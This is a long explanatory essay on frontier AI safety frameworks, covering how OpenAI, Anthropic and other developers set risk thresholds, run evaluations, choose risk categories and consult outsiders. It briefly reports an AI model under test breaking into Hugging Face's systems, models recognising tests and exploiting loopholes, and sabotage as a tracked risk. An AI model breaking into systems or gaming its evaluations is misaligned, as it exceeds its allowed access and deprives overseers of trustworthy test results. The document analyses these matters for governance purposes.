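# Whose risk priorities set the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

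## What a frontier safety framework is and how a threshold works

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its strongest models for, and what it will do when a test comes back positive. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. The first frameworks appeared in 2023 as voluntary commitments. California and the European Union have since passed laws that require the largest developers to document how they manage the most severe risks, but the companies still write their own thresholds.

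Each framework deliberately covers only a few risk categories, or domains of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, and leaves everything else to other policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers only risks the company considers catastrophic. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models, and its research on AI's effects on society for its other concerns. A company can therefore treat two harms from the same model quite differently.

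### The parts of a framework

To justify a category, a developer writes a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a model's ability could lead to a particular harm. For biological weapons, the account might begin with a person who has harmful intent and some scientific training, describe the stages at which such people usually fail, and end with a chatbot's advice getting them past the failure. The developer then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability that makes this scenario realistic. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards, restricted release or a halt.

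Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its answers. They can also restrict who may use it and protect its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft.

An evaluation is a test of whether a model has reached a threshold. Companies cannot cause the harm to test for it, so they use proxies, often exam questions on laboratory technique or exercises in breaking into computer systems.

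Developers also need to set a severity bar, the minimum harm in deaths or money that a risk must be able to cause before the framework covers it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets this at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

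Marginal risk is the additional risk a model creates compared with what people could already do with existing tools. A model that only repeats information found in library books adds almost none, however alarming the subject. The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool, especially whether last year's AI models do.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of its categories. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. "Critical" means that the model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and safeguards are then also required during development. The High threshold for biological and chemical capability is a good example because OpenAI has published both the rule and the test results for a current model.

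OpenAI's High threshold reflects a worry that terrorists and other non-state groups will attempt biological or chemical attacks with known agents more often, and succeed more often. A model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help is "meaningful" if they could not have got it from the tools available in 2021. The Critical threshold covers new agents and the experts who might design them.

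"Novice" is a little misleading here, because OpenAI defines it as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's closest equivalent gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI's definition makes the threshold easier to reach than one based on the general public, since a model needs less ability to help a biology graduate make a working weapon than to help someone with no scientific training.

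OpenAI's baseline is what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Those tools include search engines, textbooks and journal articles, but not today's chatbots. Fixing the date helps because, if OpenAI compared each new model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could enable a novice to make a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

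#### The test

OpenAI runs automated evaluations first. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", which include studies in working laboratories and attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through this process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, starts from the hypothesis that the main obstacle for a novice is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Four evaluations test for that skill.

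The virology test consists of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score that separates the top fifth of them from the rest. Astra scored 55.78%. On a second test, of 108 open-ended questions about faults in published laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36%, below the 54% threshold that OpenAI had derived from the answers of 19 scientists with doctorates.

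The results on tacit knowledge are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about things people learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. The threshold was 80%, and Astra scored 63.33% because it refused to answer many of the questions. It passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, since a refusal may hide knowledge, which raised the score to 90%. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, which would have avoided the problem. Astra also passed the last of the four tests, which requires a model to find and fix errors in protocols written by experts.

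Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. The evaluations compare the model with experts on written tests, and none of them tests novices in a laboratory. It therefore takes judgement to get from "answers better than most virologists" to "would enable a biology graduate to make a weapon". OpenAI also draws on earlier laboratory studies and accepts that further ones may change its conclusion. Two of the four evaluations may now be too easy to distinguish between strong models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

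#### The safeguards

A High finding puts conditions on release. While the model is still in development, OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet its High standard, such as encryption, strict limits on which staff can reach the model, and regular outside audits. Before release it must also guard against misuse, and here the framework asks for an argument more than a checklist. The company has to show, for every plausible route to severe harm, that at least one of these claims holds:

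- users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, even with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round its refusals;
- monitors will catch those who do get it before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale;
- the people who have access will not use the model that way.

Staff set out the evidence and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The evidence might include how long expert testers needed to break the refusals, or how fast the company fixed a jailbreak after learning of it. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase, so its risk tolerance (the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept) depends on what the people who sign off consider sufficient.

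If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, on the argument that the danger already exists and its own model adds little. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic allows itself a similar argument. When marginal risk, meaning the risk its own model adds, plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the company's risk report. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on risk.

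#### The signature

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the threat models, the test results and the Safeguards Report, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can decide without the panel's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, also writes the threshold and runs most of the tests. Outside experts may test the model or comment on the evidence when OpenAI or the panel asks them to, but the framework gives no outside body a vote on release.

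### Which developers have frameworks, and what they cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. All twelve have their headquarters in high-income countries. Eight are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other four are Google DeepMind, based in London, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The list predates the 2026 revisions, so other developers may have published frameworks since.

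Most of these frameworks share three risk categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research, in which models speed up or take over the work of building their successors. The frameworks differ in other ways, even among the three best-known developers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, includes harmful manipulation among the misuse risks, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's current table has no separate threshold for cyberattack.

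| Developer | Latest version | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |

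Thresholds bind different companies in different ways. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold. It aims to meet the industry-wide recommendations but says it cannot commit to doing so alone, because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others raced ahead. The frameworks also change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, three months after completely overhauling the policy, according to its public version log (Anthropic, 2026).

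OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It sets a much lower severity bar than the first and includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among its categories. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons reappears there almost word for word as "Tier 2". But the framework sets no capability tiers for manipulation, which shows that a company can list a category without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

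Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework may soon be replaced. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a different model. Eleven days later, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, which Axios described as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so before the Astra announcement and had still not published a new version by early December.

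OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence so far of how much force a threshold has. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and let some of the rest continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and acknowledged that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. Two days later, OpenAI made Astra generally available but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Whether a risk is on the framework's list matters because a listed risk can stop a release or, as the cyber threshold did here, delay it. The company handles unlisted risks through usage policies and monitoring, which set no level at which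 it must withhold a model.

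## How companies chose the risks and set the levels

OpenAI published its first list of risks in December 2023, but did not publish criteria for choosing them until April 2025. By then about a dozen companies had written frameworks, often borrowing from one another. The published record shows fairly well when each company added or removed a risk, but it contains fewer reasons and very few names of people outside the companies who influenced the decisions.

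### The first lists, 2023

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. Many companies later modelled their frameworks on this one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

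On December 18, OpenAI (2023) followed with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, gather resources and copy itself with little human direction. The company had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also wanted a compact list, divided so that it could assign specialists, test specially tuned models and design safeguards for one danger at a time. It mentioned no outside advisers when it explained the list. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process to look for unidentified risks.

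Each category had four levels, from low to critical, with a short reason for each level. For weapons, a model was low-risk if it helped no more than a textbook or a search engine would. It was medium if it meaningfully helped people who were already experts, and high if it enabled someone with only an introductory university biology course to create a threat. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It described the levels as "speculative" and expected research to refine them.

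### The Seoul commitments, 2024

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government said the frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The voluntary commitments covered what the thresholds should do and who should help set them.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should define their thresholds with "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Thresholds should also fit the relevant international agreements that those governments have joined.

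Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Of these six countries, the World Bank then classed only China as middle-income. The text stated no role for the government of a country without a frontier developer, however many of its citizens used the models. Because the text did not define "trusted actors", a company could have consulted Kenya or Bangladesh and still complied, but it had no obligation to do so. The phrase "as appropriate" left even the home government's role to the company's discretion.

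The signatories also agreed to explain how they had decided on their thresholds and how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks and the adequacy of the framework. They did not have to consult anyone, but a signatory that wrote nothing about consultation in its later framework left out something it had agreed to explain.

At the same summit, governments set themselves the separate aim of working out shared thresholds with companies, civil society and academia, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, later ran an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes.

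Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that published frameworks around the French deadline, and the UK government had added more signatories by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of the six are Chinese. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

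### The selection rules of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI published five criteria that a capability must meet before the company tracks it and sets thresholds for it, and credited Meta's framework in a footnote with partly informing them. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework, and they largely match OpenAI's criteria.

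| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Forum's closest feature | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm that frontier AI enables | Credibility | There is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | None | |
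| Severe | There is a plausible threat model that would create severe harm, as OpenAI defines it | Severity and scale | Effects on public safety and security could be severe and large-scale, such as severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools (for example, those of 2021) and no frontier AI; the description includes the scale, the threat actor and the cost | Heightened marginal risk | The model adds risk and is not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools, such as search engines |
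| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them | Velocity and irreversibility | Effects could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible, typically without adequate warning |

OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. The Forum is less strict and calls frameworks "especially valuable" for risks that share the four features it lists. Two of OpenAI's criteria, called here the net-new test and the suddenness test, exclude many familiar harms. The net-new test requires that nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. The suddenness test requires that people feel the harm at once or, if the harm is slow, that there is no feasible remedy.

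The measurability criterion can keep a grave risk off the list because the company has no good test for it. Something like this seems to have happened with nuclear weapons. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material. OpenAI did not match these reasons to particular criteria, but they concern whether the risk is measurable and plausible, and have little to do with whether it is severe. OpenAI also dropped persuasion. AI self-improvement is the only category it justified by naming several of the criteria, calling the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable.

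#### Different bars and baselines

Companies that agree on the criteria can still apply them very differently. OpenAI's severity threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Forum's figure is tens of billions. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times as high as xAI's. OpenAI said it wanted the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, but it did not explain how it arrived at the number.

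The companies also judge what is "new" against different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta compares a model with existing tools and resources, including other frontier models. Microsoft's comparison includes models whose weights anyone can download. Under either approach, a danger can stop counting as new once a rival's model poses it. OpenAI's example of a baseline, the tools available in 2021, avoids this.

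OpenAI redrew its levels in the same revision. It removed "low" and "medium", which it had not used in practice. In 2023 a model counted as Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known weapon. OpenAI dropped that clause, and the Critical threshold for weapons now covers highly dangerous new agents and the full automation of weapon-making. In cybersecurity, a model could previously reach Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". OpenAI lowered the requirement to many hardened, real-world critical systems, and applied the new standard when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

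#### Where the candidates came from

The Forum describes two ways to propose a risk before a company applies criteria to it. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and work out how AI might help cause it. Or they can start from a model's abilities and work out how people might misuse them. They then develop the idea through forecasts, expert surveys, historical comparisons, simulated crises and workshops.

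The choice of experts probably affects which risks are proposed. The Forum suggests inviting experts from fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, which the frameworks already cover, and a workshop of virologists is unlikely to propose fraud or unemployment as risks. The Forum says some developers consult experts from fields outside the current list, but it does not name the developers or the fields.

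### Anthropic's rewrite, 2026

Anthropic explained at length why it weakened its commitments in February 2026. One reason was the danger of pausing alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

Anthropic said much less about its list of risks. In version 3.0, it added "high-stakes sabotage", the danger that an AI system with wide access inside an important organisation could secretly make a later catastrophe more likely. It also split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as its references to cyber operations, which it had kept under "active assessment" but not made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals. They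 suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI rated a model Critical for cyber capability. Two leading developers with access to much the same research had therefore reached opposite decisions about whether cyberattack needs its own threshold.

Anthropic also raised the level at which automated AI research triggers extra measures. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic kept only the higher threshold and now sets it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Reaching the lower threshold would have obliged the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and it no longer promises to make that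 case.

In an unusual concession, Anthropic acknowledged in its new policy that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like. It concluded that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. In the meantime, Anthropic has kept revising its own policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists two new versions in April 2026 and another in May, before the current one.

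### Whose advice the companies acknowledge

Of the seven companies below, OpenAI is the most specific about advice on which risks to include. The entries for the other six rely on Stelling and colleagues' quotations and summaries of the 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Outside sources of advice | Subject of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Academic researchers, independent domain experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, "the U.S. government and its partners" | Whether a capability creates a risk of severe harm |
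| Anthropic | External experts | Tests of capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "Relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums | Capability thresholds |
| Meta | External experts, "where relevant" | Threat modelling and risk management |
| Microsoft | External review, in general terms | Not specified |
| G42 | External experts, "as deemed appropriate", and annual auditors | Tests of capabilities and safeguards; compliance |
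| Naver | None quoted; a working group, a research centre and the board are all internal | |

Much of this advice comes after the company has chosen its risks. Anthropic and G42 consult experts to help test for dangers already on their lists. Meta's threat-modelling exercises with experts, however, can lead it to consider "entirely new risk domains". OpenAI takes advice on which risks to choose, but only "where appropriate", and its own Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models.

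These companies name only their own governments. OpenAI mentions the American government, and Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections. G42 promised to give more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Naming home governments fits the Seoul wording, although Anthropic and G42 promised only to inform their governments, not to seek their views. OpenAI's phrase "and its partners" could include other countries, but OpenAI does not list any.

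Other companies are the best-documented outside influence. OpenAI credited Meta for its criteria and noted that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. G42 is a partial exception, because SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, helped write its framework. SaferAI therefore has a stake in one of the twelve documents it later scored, as disclosed in the study.

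### How the frameworks scored

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each area counts for a quarter of the overall score. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and come from an earlier risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study.

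One researcher gave initial scores in the first three areas and another did so in governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. A framework scored 0% on an item it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard, and firm promises earned more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers did not score system cards, research papers or internal practice, and they scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite.

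The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every item would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The four narrower columns below cover how companies chose their risks and set their levels.

| Developer | Overall | Public consultation or regulators' guidance | Defining risk tolerance | Finding unknown risks | Explaining exclusions |
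|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 7% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
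| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 10% |

The consultation item covers how a company decides what level of risk to accept. Google DeepMind received its 10% for mentioning research and industry forums, neither of which is a public consultation. OpenAI scored zero even though it takes advice from the US government, probably because that advice concerns which risks to track rather than how much risk to accept.

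All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Meta scored highest because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain. OpenAI quantified severity but not probability. None expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, the usual form in more established industries.

Nine companies scored zero on finding unknown risks, an item that covers open-ended testing for new kinds of danger, and no company scored above 10%. OpenAI had promised a process for finding such risks in 2023, but Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the 2025 version of its framework. Companies did somewhat better on a separate item about watching for new risks after release, where Meta and Cohere each scored 50%.

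Most companies gave no reasons for excluding risks, so a reader cannot tell whether they considered a risk and rejected it or never discussed it. Cohere did explain that it rejected radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", but it still scored only 10%.

#### What the silence shows

A zero for consultation means that the framework doesn't describe any, but some may still have taken place. Stelling and colleagues caution that companies may do more internally than they publish. Some advice on weapons is classified, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments allowed signatories to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could have spoken privately to regulators in Brazil or fraud investigators in India without mentioning it in its framework.

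Confidentiality is a much weaker explanation for the frameworks' silence about open public consultation than for their silence about private advice. A company that had invited the public to comment on its thresholds would have had good reason to say so, particularly after agreeing in Seoul to explain how the public takes part. OpenAI did list "facilitating democratic inputs" to AI among its safety work in 2023, but separately from its framework. The frameworks are therefore fairly good evidence that none of the twelve companies held an open consultation on its risk tolerance, but poor evidence about whether any of them took private advice.

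The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts that developers cannot decide alone how much risk is acceptable, writing that such decisions ultimately require "inclusive public discourse" and institutions that represent collective values. OpenAI has the next opportunity to act on this, as it rewrites its framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company will involve outside organisations but does not name them. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the old framework in July, the month before it announced the rewrite.

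## The case for a short list of extreme and sudden harms

Anthropic and OpenAI accept that AI can cause serious harm outside the categories in their frameworks. They keep those lists short because crossing a threshold can require a company to delay or stop work on a model, and in their view few harms warrant that.

### The cost of a halt

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the frameworks as sets of "if-then commitments", under which safeguards must be ready if a model reaches a threshold. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. It appeals partly because people can agree to it even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect such models late, or never, give up little, because the company only has to run tests as long as no model is close to a threshold.

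Once a model comes close to a threshold, the burden on its developer grows quickly. By mid-August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the warning about Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold, The Next Web reported. New monitoring, now compulsory for reinforcement learning on its stronger models, adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

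The public pays as well, since nobody can use a delayed model to find a drug or repair a software flaw. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, counts these lost benefits as part of the cost. In principle, a safeguard is worth requiring only if:

reduction in expected damage > cost of the safeguard + benefits lost through delay or restriction

Expected damage is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, including lost benefits, and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 2%. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguard saves an expected $2 billion and is worth having. If it would do $10 billion, the expected saving is only $200 million. Karnofsky looks for threats with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.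 Real probabilities are far less certain than these, and Karnofsky expects judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance to play a large part.

The case for a halt is strongest when nobody can undo the harm, because the company cannot correct its mistake after releasing the model. A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out its trained refusals, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Nobody can recall a released pathogen either. Karnofsky suggests that early incidents of fraud, by contrast, might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and so contain the problem before the damage becomes too great. That depends on banks having enough money and staff, which varies a great deal between countries.

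But a company does not have to halt a release every time a model crosses a threshold. It can restrict some features or some users, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so a threshold for a lesser harm could trigger a milder response. Karnofsky's answer is that developers need no threshold for safeguards that are easy to put in place, because they can adopt them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. This is sensible advice, but a company can ignore it, whereas it has promised to act on the thresholds in its published framework.

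The argument from cost also does not lead to exactly the list the companies have chosen. One of Karnofsky's six proposed thresholds is a dramatic improvement in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured, for example, in votes changed per dollar. Four months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the criteria.

### What a developer can measure before release

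A company can only hold back a dangerous model if it can tell which models are dangerous. Before giving anyone outside access, a developer can test whether a model can explain why a laboratory culture died, because that depends on the model. How much money criminals will steal with the model also depends on the criminals, the banks and the victims. This is why OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other three categories.

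Experience with the listed risks has weakened this argument. Anthropic said when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

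The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says that testing has become harder in general. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

The difference between listed and unlisted harms is therefore one of degree. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to unclear results by applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and in theory they could do the same for a harm they can barely test for. But without a usable test, the precaution would apply to every model, and the company would have no way to decide which ones to hold back. This is a good reason not to set a pre-release threshold for fraud, but a weaker reason to have no threshold of any kind, since a company can count cases of misuse after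 release.

### Limited attention

Every category in a framework needs a threat model, tests, safeguards and experts in the subject. OpenAI justified its high severity bar on these grounds. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" rather than expand it to cover every obligation the company has.

Preparing for a threshold can take years. Karnofsky's 2024 account of if-then commitments quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, and other teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. Karnofsky keeps the proposed list short partly by leaving out any ability if another ability gives early warning of it. For example, AI that could automate research in many fields might create many dangers, but Karnofsky tracks only automated research on AI itself.

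Organisations that don't sell models have also struggled to decide how much to cover. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report "following extensive consultation", dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and rigorous analysis is most useful, and to complement other work, such as a United Nations scientific panel's. The narrower report still covers more than the companies do, with sections on scams, influence campaigns and the labour market.

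Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) instead widened their scope while drafting *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first draft dealt with malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops with academics, companies, civil society and government, they added harms that build up as organisations adopt AI, and their final list of eight categories includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They warn that focusing narrowly on misuse of advanced, "at times futuristic" capabilities could detract from dealing with existing hazards.

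OpenAI's recent record suggests that a short list does not guarantee attention to what is on it. The company tracked only three categories, including cybersecurity, but was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A longer list would not have prevented that mistake and might have made others more likely. But the number of risks a company can attend to also depends on how many people it hires for the work, which is a spending decision.

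### Leaving other harms to other policies

Companies can keep the list short and address other harms through other policies. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it deals with persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI (2026) similarly puts job losses and deepfakes under "AI resilience" in its public policy agenda, separately from frontier model safety.

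The main objection is that these other policies rarely stop a release. A usage policy applies to a model that is already on sale, and the company can rewrite the policy at will. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. The change drew wide attention only after the news site The Intercept reported it.

Frameworks are also voluntary and also change, but outsiders read the changes closely, so a company is unlikely to weaken its framework unnoticed. Williams and Freund, for instance, worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

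A better reply from defenders of a short list is that the company can address some harms after release. A team that monitors real use can spot a new scam and close the accounts behind it, while a test designed months earlier would probably miss it. For harms like this, a fast response may protect people better than a delayed launch. But this is not a reason for the company to decide case by case. It could publish in advance how much misuse would make it restrict a feature or withdraw a model, and could do so outside the framework if it wanted to keep the framework short.

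### Whether every country recognises the same risks

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that the risks in frameworks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions", and that established international laws and norms may already apply to some of them. It says cultural factors might shape how people perceive other AI risks. If everyone already recognises the risks in frameworks, companies based in a handful of rich countries can each set one threshold for the whole world without imposing their own values on anyone.

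The claim is convincing for biological and chemical weapons, since almost every country has joined the treaties that ban them. A San Francisco developer that refuses to help make nerve gas is doing what Kenya and Bangladesh would want. Governments disagree much more about where political persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a company that set a global threshold for manipulation would have to take sides.

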